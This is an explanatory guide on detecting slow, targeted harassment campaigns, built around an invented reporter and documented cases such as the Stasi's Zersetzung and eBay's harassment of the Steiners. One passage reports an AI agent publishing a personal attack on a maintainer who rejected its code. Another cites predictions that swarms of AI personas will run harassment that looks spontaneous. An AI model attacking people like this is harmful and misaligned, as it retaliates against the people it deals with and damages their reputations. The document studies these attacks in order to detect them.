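# Detecting slow, targeted harassment and reputation attacks

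## What a slow campaign against one person is

A slow harassment campaign is a planned series of hostile acts against one person. The organiser spreads the acts over enough months, accounts and channels that each one looks like ordinary criticism or bad luck. They can be insults, complaints to an employer, false reviews or bad-faith reports to a social media platform. Such campaigns are hard to detect because people in public life also receive hostility that nobody has organised.

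Joan Pell is an invented reporter who covers the council and planning disputes for a newspaper in a mid-sized town. Over one year she gets 41 hostile replies on a social media platform, from 34 accounts. Two people write to her editor, one in March and one in September, to accuse her of bias. During the summer, a local history book she wrote some years ago gets nine one-star reviews in five weeks. In November the platform suspends her account for abuse, though she can't think of a post that broke the rules. Most reporters would dismiss any one of these events, but Pell has listed them all together, and together they look like a plot against her.

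It may be one. It may also be one of three other things.

### Four explanations

The incidents may have unrelated causes and have fallen in the same year by chance. A moderator may have misread one of Pell's posts, a book club may have chosen her book and hated it, and two readers may have had grievances of their own. Pell also started her list after she became worried, going back through the year and recording whatever was hostile. A colleague who did the same might end up with a list nearly as long.

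Organic criticism means hostile or critical statements from people who each decided independently to make them. Pell writes about parking charges and housing estates, and people who lose money or a view over such things get angry. Critics may agree with one another, use the same insults and be thoroughly unpleasant, but their criticism is still organic if nobody recruited them. IFTAS's *Online Harassment*, a guide for volunteer moderators, treats robust disagreement as normal but treats personal attacks, repeated targeting and intimidation as unacceptable. It also warns that people occasionally report legitimate criticism as harassment because they dislike being challenged. Pell could be doing this in good faith.

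In an undirected pile-on, many real people attack one person after seeing the same post or story, and nobody assigns them to do it. Alice Marwick, a communication scholar at the University of North Carolina, calls this process "morally motivated networked harassment". Someone accuses the target of breaking a community's moral norm. An amplifier, often an account with a large following, passes the accusation on. The amplifier's followers share the norm, feel outrage, and send the target insults or threats, which also shows the rest of the community that they support the norm. The target often goes quiet, and the harassment reinforces the norm.

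The amplifier in this model doesn't have to ask anyone to do anything. One of Marwick's interviewees pointed out that platform staff might recognise fifty messages from one person as harassment, but are less likely to recognise it when a popular account makes a single dismissive post and fifty followers each send one message.

Marwick built the model from interviews with 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine who had worked on platform safety. She tried to recruit people who had harassed others but couldn't, so her account of motives rests on what targets and platform staff observed or inferred. The interviews are decent evidence for the sequence of events but weaker evidence for why the harassers acted.

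Amplifying an attack can be hard to distinguish from directing one. The interviewee who made the point about fifty messages also described an account with around 50,000 followers whose owner had a reputation for pointing them at people. Someone who picks a target and posts knowing what will follow is close to running a campaign, but an outsider can rarely prove that the person knew. A few people can also lead a campaign openly. Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of a hate campaign* describes a smear drive against a Guatemalan editor that a small number of voices led in this way.

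A pile-on doesn't fit Pell's year very well, since Marwick has in mind many people sending messages within a fairly short time. But accusations can linger. In several of Marwick's cases, people compiled dossiers of the target's supposed misdeeds, or forum members kept coming back to the same person. If members of an online neighbourhood group have decided that Pell is in a developer's pocket, they could post three or four hostile replies a month for as long as the grudge lasts, without anyone coordinating them.

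The remaining explanation is an organised campaign, in which one person or group plans, pays for, directs or automates hostile acts against a target. One person can run such a campaign alone. In the Ontario case *Caplan v. Atas*, which McMillan's *Cyber Justice* summarises, a single defendant attacked as many as 150 people over more than fifteen years, in thousands of anonymous and pseudonymous posts. Software can also write the attacks. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a volunteer software maintainer's account of a personal attack published by an AI agent, a program that acts online with little supervision, after the maintainer rejected its code. One article is hardly a campaign, but an operator could have such a program publish attacks for a year.

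The incidents on the list may not all have the same explanation. An organiser might have written the two complaints and the nine reviews while real readers wrote the replies, which would help the organiser by making everything else look natural. Taken alone, the suspension could be a moderator's mistake, or it could result from what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls mass reporting, in which people coordinate false reports to get an account taken down. So it usually helps to work out which incidents belong together before trying to explain them.

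Harassment of Pell need not be organised, though published definitions differ on this. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Targeted harassment* requires the harassment to be "coordinated and organized". IFTAS requires only repeated, unsolicited behaviour against a person, whether from one abuser or many, and warns moderators against dismissing low-level abuse whose effects add up. Under the IFTAS definition, Pell may have a good claim to help even if no campaign exists, so a finding that no one organised the abuse should not be taken to mean that it did no harm.

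### Coordination and inauthenticity

Whether hostile accounts work together is a separate question from whether they are fake, which people who suspect a campaign tend to ask first. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harmfulness as three independent properties. For example, activists can coordinate under their own names, while a malicious person with one false profile can deceive people without coordinating with anyone. Automation is independent too, and the paper cites studies that found little or no correlation between whether accounts coordinate and whether software runs them.

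In Pell's town, a residents' association might use its public page to ask members to write to her editor, which is coordination without any pretence. A retired builder with a grudge might reply to her from an account with a stolen photograph, which is deceptive but not coordinated. If he runs twelve such accounts, his activity is both, even though he is one man.

Meta's term for the combination is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which researchers have widely adopted. In general use it means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Meta has changed its wording several times. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces it from 2018, when Facebook described groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. In October 2019 the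 company made fake accounts central to the definition. At the time it was mainly looking for political influence operations. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) counted more than 50 networks that his team had announced and removed in the previous year, some of them ahead of major elections.

Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators actively try to evade detection or appear authentic. The network of accounts may belong to a single person, so the builder with twelve profiles is not excluded for working alone. An earlier version covered only operators who primarily sought to manipulate public debate. That condition, which Meta has since deleted, would have made the policy hard to apply to a private vendetta against a local reporter.

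Coordinated inauthentic behaviour and an organised campaign against a person can each occur without the other. A network of fake accounts may exist to praise a politician and never attack anyone. An organiser may use a private chat group to direct real people who post as themselves. Mannocci and colleagues give a well-known example of real people acting together. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stay away. They used no fake accounts, so a search for fake accounts would have missed them. Facebook's head of security said that the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for that reason and because the teenagers did not set out to mislead Facebook's users.

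If the letters from members of the residents' association are hostile, the association is running an organised campaign in the sense defined above, but it may also be doing what citizens are entitled to do. Mannocci and colleagues observe that a coordinated effort to criticise a public figure can look harmful to its target and like justified activism to its supporters. Proof that a campaign is organised is therefore not enough to show wrongdoing, and deception, threats and false statements have to be considered separately.

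### What makes a campaign slow

A campaign is slow when each account acts only a few times, the acts stretch over a long period, and they reach the target through several channels. Many of the signals investigators rely on are signs of a sudden burst instead. *The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on women journalists, quotes earlier research that took a spike of abusive replies within one or two minutes of a post as a possible sign of coordination. Such a spike is a sensible signal where it occurs, but Pell's 41 replies arrived nine days apart on average.

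The most natural check, looking at what each account has done, fails when each account has done very little. IFTAS tells moderators to watch for one account that keeps returning to a target, or for a crowd of accounts that arrives suddenly. Pell's case fits neither pattern. The 34 accounts that replied to her did so barely more than once each, so a moderator who opens any one account's history will find only a rude remark or two. Low activity also weakens statistical methods, which commonly link two accounts when they *repeatedly* do similar things close together in time. If two accounts have each replied to Pell once, an analyst has only one coincidence with which to link them.

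Until recently, running many accounts this quietly took a lot of labour. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) predicts that groups of AI-controlled personas will do it with little labour, producing harassment that looks spontaneous, adapts to the target's responses and can go on indefinitely.

A campaign's long duration makes it hard to detect because a detector has to decide how close in time two acts must be to count as related. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested that choice on reposts from 14 influence campaigns whose member accounts were already known, using time windows from ten seconds to one day. Short windows often found groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts, but in some campaigns they rarely found such a group because the operators did not act close enough together in time. Longer windows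 caught more of the slower activity but also included ordinary users who had shared the same posts for their own reasons. These were political operations rather than attacks on one person, so the exact results may not carry over, but the trade-off does. Connecting Pell's March complaint with her September one would take a window of months rather than a day, which would also connect many unrelated people in the town.

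Duration also makes comparisons with the recent past unreliable. An alarm that compares this week's hostility with last month's will catch a sudden jump, but if hostility grows by only a reply or so each month, the alarm's baseline rises with it.

Spreading the acts over several channels means nobody holds all the evidence. The platform has the replies and the records of who reported Pell's account. Her editor has the letters. The bookseller has the reviews, and perhaps the addresses from which people posted them. Each sees a small, unremarkable problem. Analysts therefore lose one of their better tools, which is to combine evidence from several types of action. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) shows that this can expose a group that stays invisible in each type alone. Usually the target, or someone close to them, ends up combining the evidence.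 In the Atas case, a plaintiff's relative traced 3,747 posts on 77 websites, according to Canada Employment Human Rights Law's *new tort of internet harassment*.

A well-hidden campaign looks like an ordinary bad year, so Pell cannot count the absence of a burst as evidence of a campaign merely because a clever organiser would have avoided one. She needs evidence that a campaign would produce and the other three explanations mostly would not.

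### Five terms for judging a claim

The *baseline* is the rate of hostile incidents that a comparable person would face without an organised campaign. For Pell, the comparison group is other reporters on local papers who cover planning rows and post about as often as she does. Without a baseline, it is impossible to tell whether 41 replies is unusually high.

The *base rate*, despite its similar name, is the share of all examined cases in which an organised campaign really exists. If a newspaper union investigated every member's suspicion of a campaign, the base rate would be the fraction of those suspicions that were correct. It is hard to measure for slow campaigns because the most effective ones may never be counted.

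*Sensitivity* is the share of real campaigns that a test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of cases without a campaign that it flags. Loosening a test usually raises both. A claim that a tool "catches 90% of campaigns" gives only its sensitivity, and a tool that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100%.

A *null model* is a statistical description of what the data would look like if the accounts acted independently. It has to allow for the coincidences that often occur among independent people, who react to the same news, are awake at the same hours, and sometimes post so much that they overlap with everyone. Iannucci and colleagues argue that a group's behavior is evidence of coordination only if these expected patterns and the resulting coincidences cannot explain it. They cite earlier research that seemed to show states coordinating their influence operations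 with one another. The statistical evidence for that coordination disappeared when other researchers added ordinary accounts as controls.

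## Documented campaigns and how they came to light

Joan Pell could judge her year more easily by comparing it with real campaigns. Four are documented well enough to be useful, though the strength of the evidence varies. The files of East Germany's secret police record what its officers planned against dissidents. The online marketplace eBay has admitted what its staff did to two newsletter publishers. American prosecutors have accused 34 Chinese police officers of running fake accounts but have not proved it. A research group inferred from public posts that about fifty Twitter users were urging one another to attack journalists and campaigners.

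Not all of these campaigns were slow. eBay's lasted less than three weeks, but it is useful because it shows how the organisers disguised it and what exposed them.

### Zersetzung in East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used the term *Zersetzung*, usually translated as "decomposition", for covertly wrecking the reputations, careers and relationships of people it considered enemies. In the country's first decades the Stasi rarely used such methods, because it could simply arrest people. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a short history from the Brandenburg state commissioner for the legacy of the communist dictatorship, traces the change to the 1970s. East Germany opened diplomatic relations with many other states, joined the United Nations and signed an international commitment to respect human rights, and Western embassies and press offices opened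 in East Berlin. The government still wanted to suppress its critics, but less visibly.

Minister Erich Mielke's Directive 1/76, issued in 1976, set out the procedure. Stasi-Mediathek's *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76* (1976), the Stasi archive's page on the document, quotes two measures officers could use against an individual. They could systematically discredit the person by combining true, checkable and damaging facts with damaging claims that were false but believable and impossible to refute. They could also organise a series of professional and social failures to undermine the person's self-confidence. Officers had to write a detailed plan for each operation and get a senior officer to approve it. Plans against organisations, groups or prominent people went to the minister or his deputy. Officers often combined measures over a long period. In *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management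 of "Operational Cases"*, Mielke (1976) also ordered his officers to follow the secrecy rules strictly.

According to LAkD, targets could fairly easily recognise setbacks at work and spiteful decisions by officials as repression, since everyone knew that the state controlled employers and public offices. Private troubles were much harder to recognise. To break up a couple, the Stasi might have an informer seduce one of them, or arrange phone calls and letters that seemed to reveal an affair. Because marriages often fail for ordinary reasons, there was always an innocent explanation. Officers repeatedly entered the flat of one woman, who kept it very tidy, and conspicuously changed something in it. She could find no rational explanation, and LAkD writes that the experience literally drove her mad.

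In Jena, the Stasi planned to spread a rumour that Siegfried Reiprich, a member of a circle it was investigating, was one of its informers. In November 1976 officers arrested several people from the circle but deliberately left Reiprich alone, not even calling him in for questioning. Interrogators then told or hinted to the prisoners that he had testified against them. After the Stasi had deported the prisoners to the West, some of them discussed their suspicions of him in public. The rumour was not fully dispelled until the Stasi's files became available, more than thirteen years after the arrests.

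The prisoners' mistake was reasonable, because they were in jail and Reiprich was free. If he had kept a list like Pell's, he would have had little to write down at first, because the central act against him was that the police did not come.

A target who asked the authorities for help could make things worse. In 1983 the Stasi was trying to break up a peace group that met in a church in Berlin's Pankow district. It circulated doctored photographs in the parish to suggest that the group's pastor was cheating on her partner. After four weeks she filed a police complaint against persons unknown. The Stasi had the police summon her friends, her relatives and complete strangers for questioning, which spread the rumour further and made it more credible. When she tried to withdraw the complaint, the police refused. Months later they closed the case without a result.

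Wolfgang Templin, another opponent of the regime, did manage to expose what the Stasi was doing to him. Strangers began turning up at his home to buy or sell things. Each had placed a classified advertisement and received a card, apparently from Templin, making the best offer. Goods were scarce in East Germany and people depended on such advertisements, so the visitors were often furious. Templin asked them for the cards and kept them. Over several weeks, visitors became easier to calm because he could show them the cards he had collected.

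The visits taken together made it very hard to believe that Templin was a practical joker or a cheat, though any one visitor had good reason to think so. A joker would hardly have stayed at home to apologise to everyone he had fooled. Then carriers announced deliveries of live chicks, and detectives came to ask about the scale of his business. Templin took the story to the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the Stasi broke off the operation after the magazine published a report.

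Templin's case was unusual, because for most targets the evidence came from the Stasi's own files after the state had collapsed. Even with the files, LAkD considers it hard to say how many people the method harmed. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 people had suffered lasting damage.

### eBay and the Steiners

Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, publish EcommerceBytes, a newsletter about online marketplaces. By the spring of 2019, eBay executives were frustrated with its reporting and with an anonymous critic who commented on its articles under the name Fidomaster. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States of America v. eBay Inc* (2024), which charged the company, reproduces the messages that followed. On August 1, after Ina Steiner wrote about an eBay lawsuit, the chief executive texted the head of communications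 that if they were ever going to "take her down", this was the time. The head of communications passed the message to Jim Baugh, who ran eBay's security department.

eBay later admitted that Baugh and six members of his team then harassed the couple from about August 5 to August 23, according to U.S. Attorney's Office's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign* (2024). There had also been a quieter prelude. In June one of Baugh's men had flown to Boston and scrawled "Fidomaster" on the Steiners' fence, and Baugh had phoned their home in the middle of the night and hung up. For the next two months the Steiners had some graffiti and a silent call to go on, and neither pointed to a large company in California.

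In August the harassment became much more frequent. Someone using the Twitter account @Tui_Elei asked Ina Steiner what her problem with eBay was, saying that "we" paid the rent by selling there. When she didn't reply, the same account was used to send her obscene abuse. Live spiders, cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a book on surviving the death of a spouse arrived at the couple's house. Neighbours received pornography addressed to David Steiner. Online advertisements invited strangers to the house for a yard sale, a party and sex. Baugh and his colleagues flew in and followed David Steiner around town in rented cars.

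*Criminal Complaint* (Wilson, 2020) reports that the team meant the messages to look as if they came from eBay sellers who disapproved of the newsletter. Mark Wilson, the FBI agent on the case, learned this from a witness who had taken part in the planning. The cover was plausible because people whose income depends on eBay might well resent a journalist who writes that sellers are leaving it for Amazon. On August 21, Stephanie Popp, a manager in eBay's security department, used three accounts to stage what looked like a public conversation among three people about Ina Steiner. One account asked for the Steiners' address, another supplied it, and the third carried the name of a real eBay seller. Popp then emailed pictures of the exchange to her colleagues, remarking that Steiner was "really bringing out some angry Twitter users".

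Blaming angry sellers for the funeral wreath still implied malice, but it did not implicate eBay. Bloomberg Law's *EBay's Alleged Stalkers Exposed After Boston Couple's Sleuthing* (2020) reports that the Natick police at first dismissed the incidents as pranks. Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain on Baugh's team, spoke to a detective and told his colleagues that the police had initially attributed the couple's reports to paranoia. Gilbert lied to many people that month, but he had little reason to mislead the colleagues who relied on him to learn what the police knew.

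Gilbert also suggested bringing the police a dossier on the Steiners, and wrote that he wanted to "make them look crazy". On August 21 he phoned the couple as an eBay employee and offered the company's help in stopping the harassment. The team had planned this call from the start and named it the White Knight Strategy. They hoped the Steiners would be grateful, think better of eBay, and help it identify Fidomaster.

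Police uncovered the campaign through the harassers' rented cars. On August 16 the Steiners reported that a minivan had been following them, but they had one letter of the number plate wrong and the police could not identify it. Two days later David Steiner photographed the plate of a second car. The police traced it to a rental company, then to an eBay contractor named Veronica Zea, and then to her hotel in Boston. The harassers had also sent the Steiners a pizza at 4:30 in the morning, and the police traced a prepaid card used for pizza to a supermarket in Santa Clara, California, where a security camera had filmed Zea buying cards. According to Ina Steiner, another pizza and the wreath were ordered with the same phone number.

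The police then contacted eBay, whose lawyers opened an internal investigation. Members of the team deleted messages and lied to the investigators, but the FBI obtained records from Apple and statements from people who had taken part. Baugh complained to the head of communications that "small town police got a couple of rental car plates" and traced them to his people.

Baugh's team had been careful online, using prepaid phones, foreign email accounts and software that hides a computer's location. In Wilson's account, the breakthrough came from a car. The police probably would not have got so far so quickly if the team had stayed in California and only posted messages. The Steiners' record-keeping also mattered, since a single wrong letter had been enough to stop the first inquiry.

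A court convicted all seven participants, and Baugh received 57 months in prison. eBay paid a $3 million penalty, the maximum for the charges. The Steiners' civil suit took longer. A settlement reached in February 2026 collapsed in June, and a new one worth $55.7 million followed on July 27, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *7 former eBay employees charged in harassment campaign against journalists*. Of that, eBay and its former executives pay $48.7 million to the couple, and the rest goes to charities. Simpson (2026) reports in *Insurer Says eBay Not Covered for $55.7M Settlement for Harassing Mass. Couple* that eBay may not recover the money from its insurer, which argues that its policy does not cover the settlement.

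### The 912 Special Project Working Group

In April 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed a criminal complaint against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Prosecutors allege that the officers belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, worked from a ministry building in Beijing, and targeted Chinese dissidents living abroad, including some in the United States.

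Stars and Stripes (2023) describes an example from the court papers that shows roughly what an onlooker could see. On September 15, 2021, a Facebook user named Marlon Pindos, apparently from the Philippines, posted a video about a critic of the Chinese government who had fled to New York. The caption said that the man "brags and cheats every day". Other users soon joined in, including one under the name Lacey Sutton, who wrote in Chinese that the man was really disgusting.

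Exiled dissidents have plenty of genuine critics, so a few rude comments under a video would not normally seem suspicious. People also write in second languages and use invented names, so an account called Lacey Sutton insulting a dissident in Chinese was not proof of a campaign, though it might have made a sceptical reader wonder. The accounts also had little visible reach. Engadget's *DOJ alleges China used a troll farm to target Chinese government critics* (2023) noted from the prosecutors' screenshots that many had no more than a dozen followers. A low follower count can be a sign of a fake account, but people who rarely use the site often have few followers too.

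Prosecutors allege in the complaint that the group created thousands of false personas over several years, many of them posing as Americans. No single target could have seen the full extent of such an operation. According to the Justice Department's announcement, reproduced in part in Slashdot's *China Security Unit Targeted US With Fake Social-Media Scheme, Prosecutors Allege* (2023), officers opened accounts with temporary email addresses and had them interact with other users so that the group would not seem to be flooding the site. If that is accurate, the officers added ordinary behaviour to defeat checks for single-purpose accounts.

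The evidence connecting these accounts to the police came from inside the operation. SC Media (2023) quotes an FBI affidavit that draws on the group's "internal records and communications", and reports that officers worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten people. Nobody could have learned the size of the shifts from the posts, although an analyst might have noticed that the accounts were active at all hours.

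Prosecutors had not proved any of this in court when they announced it. A complaint sets out what investigators believe, and a judge needs only probable cause to issue an arrest warrant, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Lawfare (2023) reported that the two charges were conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment, and that all 34 defendants were thought to be in China and at large. The posts were public, but the claim that Chinese police officers wrote them is an allegation, though a detailed one that apparently rests on the group's own documents. The eBay case also began with an FBI affidavit, but it ended in guilty pleas and an admission by the company, so it is a more reliable example.

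### Tags that came before attacks

In 2018 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies online influence operations, described a group of about fifty Twitter accounts in *#TrollTracker*. The accounts had apparently been harassing critics of the Syrian and Russian governments for at least eighteen months. The targets included journalists, the director of Human Rights Watch and researchers who investigated possible war crimes. A member of the group would quote a critic's post and tag other members, so that Twitter notified them. Some of them would then insult the critic.

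On April 20, 2018, Heather Stewart, the political editor of the *Guardian*, received about ten times as many mentions on Twitter as the day before, and most were bitterly hostile. Mentions peaked at 887 in one hour. Between 10:25 and 10:32 that morning, a single account posted three tweets that quoted her and tagged just under fifty other accounts. One of the tagged accounts insulted her fifteen minutes after being tagged, and more followed into the afternoon. The language was fairly mild, with words like "crap" and "BS", and DFRLab accepts that none of the posts would have been especially intimidating on its own.

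The hostility toward Stewart had an obvious innocent explanation, and it was largely correct. She had just published an article, based on a British government analysis, that named two Twitter accounts as Russian bots. Both belonged to real people who openly supported the Syrian and Russian governments and were understandably annoyed. The *Guardian* corrected the article. DFRLab treated their angry replies, and the amplification by their followers, as hostile but not as targeted harassment. It attributed about 350 retweets and comments to the account that did the tagging and the accounts it tagged, which was roughly a fifth of all Stewart's mentions on the day of the apparently coordinated attack.

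The case of Ken Roth, then the director of Human Rights Watch, is better evidence. In March 2018 he shared an article about the deaths of critics of the Russian government. Fifteen minutes later the same account quoted his post and tagged the group. One minute after that, a tagged user called Roth an idiot. That user did not follow Roth when DFRLab checked in May, so the user more likely found the post through the tag than by chance.

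DFRLab notes that the tags often failed. In December 2017 a member twice tagged others about a *Guardian* reporter, Olivia Solon, and got no response. In May 2018 the group's most active tagger called for a "tsunami" of replies to a member of parliament who had shared one of Solon's articles. Three members had replied before the call. Just one more replied afterwards, only to challenge him to quote facts from the article.

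These failures weaken the case somewhat. DFRLab analysed a sample of incidents and did not calculate how often a tag led to an attack, or how often the same people attacked critics whom nobody had tagged. Comparing those two rates would show how much the tags added, since the members were vocal partisans who followed the same news, and some of them would have insulted Stewart or Solon anyway. The examples do establish that members repeatedly tried to direct one another's attention to particular people, and at least once openly asked for a wave of replies.

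DFRLab also asked the users what they had intended. Most answered with abuse, and a few offered partial justifications. For lack of a better explanation, DFRLab concluded that the users had meant to incite insults. This inference is weak because people who dislike a research group may refuse to answer its questions whatever they intended. The "tsunami" post is much better evidence of intent.

Several of the accounts belonged to people who posted under their own names, so this was not simply a network of false identities. It is a borderline case between an organised campaign and the undirected pile-on that Marwick described. The open request for replies suggests that at least that episode was organised, even though it didn't work.

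### What gave the organisers away

The content of the abuse did little to identify the organisers in any of the four cases. Investigators learned more from evidence of organisation: a plan in a file, a hired car, internal police records and a list of tagged names. Templin's cards were similar evidence, because they showed that somebody had been answering advertisements in his name on a large scale. Anyone who dislikes the target might be hostile, but few independent critics would have reason to rent a car in Boston or forge a postcard.

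For Pell, this suggests concentrating on the items on her list that took someone some work to produce. The two letters to her editor and the nine book reviews may share an address, a payment or a phrase that nobody would come up with independently. The 41 replies are probably less informative, unless a platform can see a connection between the accounts that she cannot.

Targets also could not obtain much of the decisive evidence themselves. Reiprich got his only after a government fell, the Steiners needed the police to trace a number plate, and the dissidents in the 912 case needed the FBI. Only the Twitter group coordinated in public, and DFRLab remarked that this method was relatively crude and revealed the group's size and membership. If the same fifty people had used a private chat, Stewart would have received much the same insults, but an outside researcher would have had only their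 timing as evidence of coordination.

Organisers also exploited the people a target would turn to for help. The Stasi used the police to spread the rumour about the pastor, and Gilbert offered to help the Steiners with harassment he was helping to run. An offer of help is not evidence of guilt, but an investigator who relies on a suspect organisation's account, as Gilbert hoped the Natick police would, may end up investigating the target.

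### The campaigns nobody caught

Known campaigns are a biased sample because they include only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose 100 campaigns are under way, half crude and half careful, and investigators catch 20 of the crude ones and two of the careful ones. Crude campaigns then make up 20 of the 22 known campaigns, or 91%, but only half of the total. This distortion appears whenever carelessness makes a campaign easier to catch. A detection tool tested only on exposed campaigns will therefore probably miss more of the hidden ones than its test results suggest.

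The Stasi files partly get around this problem, because they record operations that the targets never recognised. LAkD notes that Zersetzung measures tended to fail and come to light when people could recognise them. Its examples fit that pattern, since Templin exposed a fairly absurd operation involving crowds of strangers and live chicks, while a much subtler one against Reiprich kept working for years. But a handful of examples chosen for a short history can't show how common the subtle operations were. A private organiser would also find them hard to copy, because the Stasi had informers, could enter people's homes and could tell the police whom to question.

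Undetected campaigns are probably more careful than the known ones, but nobody can say by how much, or how many there are. It would be a mistake to treat that uncertainty as grounds for suspicion. Besides missing undetected campaigns, collections of famous cases also leave out false alarms, because mistaken suspicions seldom end up in court files.

Jim Baugh believed that eBay was itself the victim of a concealed attack on its reputation, in which the Steiners were secretly working with Fidomaster or were Fidomaster themselves. He had a team of professional analysts look for proof, and they used a fake social media account to try to trick Fidomaster into admitting a connection. Wilson reports that the analysts never found evidence of one, and that Baugh, according to a witness, remained convinced that David Steiner or possibly his wife was behind the Fidomaster account.

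## How much hostility is normal, and how to detect a slow rise

Joan Pell can't tell from her list whether she has had an abnormal year, because she kept no list in earlier years to compare it with, and she probably searched hardest through the months that worried her.

### Fixing the count in advance

Pell should write down what counts as an incident before she starts counting. She might include any message, post, review or complaint that insults her, threatens her or accuses her of dishonesty, and leave out messages that merely say an article is wrong. She also needs a rule for repeated messages. Five replies from an angry reader in ten minutes could count as five incidents or one, and the choice will change her monthly total a good deal. Either rule will work if she applies it as strictly in quiet months as in bad ones.

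She can borrow some categories from *Guidelines for monitoring online violence against female journalists*, in which Posetti, Maynard and Shabbir divide abuse into threats, attacks on credibility, personal attacks and attacks on a person's beliefs. They advise monitors to record minor as well as extreme abuse, on every platform the journalist uses and over long periods. Someone who logged only threats would miss the constant, low-volume abuse they call "networked gaslighting", which undermines the target's confidence in her own understanding of reality.

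Their credibility category covers any language implying that a journalist can't be trusted, so it includes both paid smears and complaints from residents who sincerely believe that Pell favours developers. Such complaints do no harm in a baseline, which is supposed to include ordinary hostility, as long as the counts for other reporters include them too.

For each incident, Pell should save the date, the channel, the account name, a link, a screenshot and whatever the person was responding to. Her editor and the bookseller hold part of the evidence, so she has to ask them for it. Pell is the person least able to read rude messages about herself neutrally, so ideally someone else decides which entries meet the definition, without knowing which month or which reporter they come from.

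### Finding comparable people

People in the comparison group should do a similar job to the target, be about as visible and cover the same subjects. Analysts should count everyone's incidents over the same months and under the same rules. Hostility varies a lot by subject. A Spanish survey described in Catalan News' *Over half of climate scientists speaking in media face harassment or insults* (2024) found that 53% of scientists who discussed climate change in the media had been harassed or insulted. The figure was 74% among researchers who covered Covid-19. An analyst who compared a Covid researcher with climate scientists would therefore mistake some of the hostility to the subject for hostility to the person.

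The normal level of hostility also depends on a person's position. Hiller (2026), who directs the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University project that tracks political violence, reports that American mayors face disproportionately more threats and harassment than other local officials. Women and members of minorities often face more as well, so comparing Pell with male colleagues might make her year look abnormal when it is typical for women on her beat. It would still be a bad year, and perhaps her employer should do something about it, but it wouldn't be evidence that someone was organising the hostility.

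Visibility is the easiest of these to adjust for. Suppose Pell posted 500 times during the year and received 41 hostile replies, while a colleague on another paper posted 200 times and received 18. Pell received more than twice as many hostile replies, but her rate was 8.2 per 100 posts and her colleague's was 9, so the colleague had a slightly worse year by that measure. An analyst can also divide hostile replies by total replies to adjust for audience size.

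Comparison groups also have problems. One of the other reporters may be the target of a real campaign, which would inflate the average, so the median is usually safer. A very prominent person may have no real equivalents. Persuading five reporters to keep a log for a year also takes effort, so most people who suspect a campaign use surveys instead.

### What the surveys measure

Recent surveys show that hostility toward people in public roles is common. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) found in a late 2025 survey that 75% of 354 women journalists and media workers had experienced online violence in the course of their work. *When the public turns hostile* (Bergia and Weinberg, 2026) surveyed 519 members of parliament around the world, and 71% reported violence from the public, which in this study includes online insults. Among American local election officials,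 32% told the Brennan Center (2026) that they had been threatened, harassed or abused because of their job, down from 38% in 2025. For researchers, Elephant in the Lab's *When scientists are targeted* cites a 2025 Finnish survey in which a third of respondents had experienced attacks.

These percentages can't be ranked because the surveys used different questions and selected respondents in different ways. Posetti and her colleagues recruited through professional networks and state that their results aren't generalisable. Bergia and Weinberg found that earlier studies of politicians put the share affected at about 30% to 98%. The highest figure comes from 54 members of New Zealand's parliament who were asked about harassment on social media, and one of the lowest comes from 1,495 candidates in a British election.

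Pell wants to know how many incidents a month are normal, but surveys mostly report how many people have had at least one. Asking about a fixed period helps. In a survey of American local officials that KVPR (2023) reported on, almost half said they had been insulted in the past three months, a third had been harassed, and just under a fifth had been threatened. But if half of a group has been insulted in three months, each member could be getting an average of about one insult every four months, or half of them could be getting one every day and the rest none. The survey result would be the same, but Pell's 41 replies would look extreme in the first group and mild in the second.

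Message counts are closer to what she needs. Bergia and Weinberg cite two studies. One found that 2.57% of 270,000 tweets from two months of the Brexit debate were abusive or hateful, and the other classed 7% of messages to Finnish cabinet ministers as potentially harmful. The studies used different definitions, so the difference between the two rates means little. An analyst could avoid that problem by running the same tool on the replies to Pell and to her comparison group.

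Official records have a different weakness, because they depend on people's willingness to complain. According to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), far more women journalists now go to the police than in 2020. Yet the share who had experienced online violence went only from 73% to 75% between the two surveys, which was not a statistically significant change. Anyone measuring hostility by police reports alone would have concluded that it had doubled.

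### Five years of attacks on Maria Ressa

Maria Ressa, a Filipino-American journalist, co-founded the Manila news site Rappler and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. ICFJ's *Maria Ressa* (2021), a joint study by the International Center for Journalists, the University of Sheffield and Rappler, measured the hostility against her in unusual detail. It used 399,131 tweets directed at her between December 2019 and February 2021, and about 57,000 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. More than 9,400 of the comments came from her professional page, and most of the other Facebook material came from Rappler's database of public posts.

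Computer scientists at Sheffield used language-analysis software to find abuse and sort it by theme. About 60% of the abuse attacked Ressa's credibility as a journalist, and over 40% was personal. On her Facebook page, 54% of the comments fell into clusters of attacks and 4% supported her, or roughly 14 attacks for every supportive comment.

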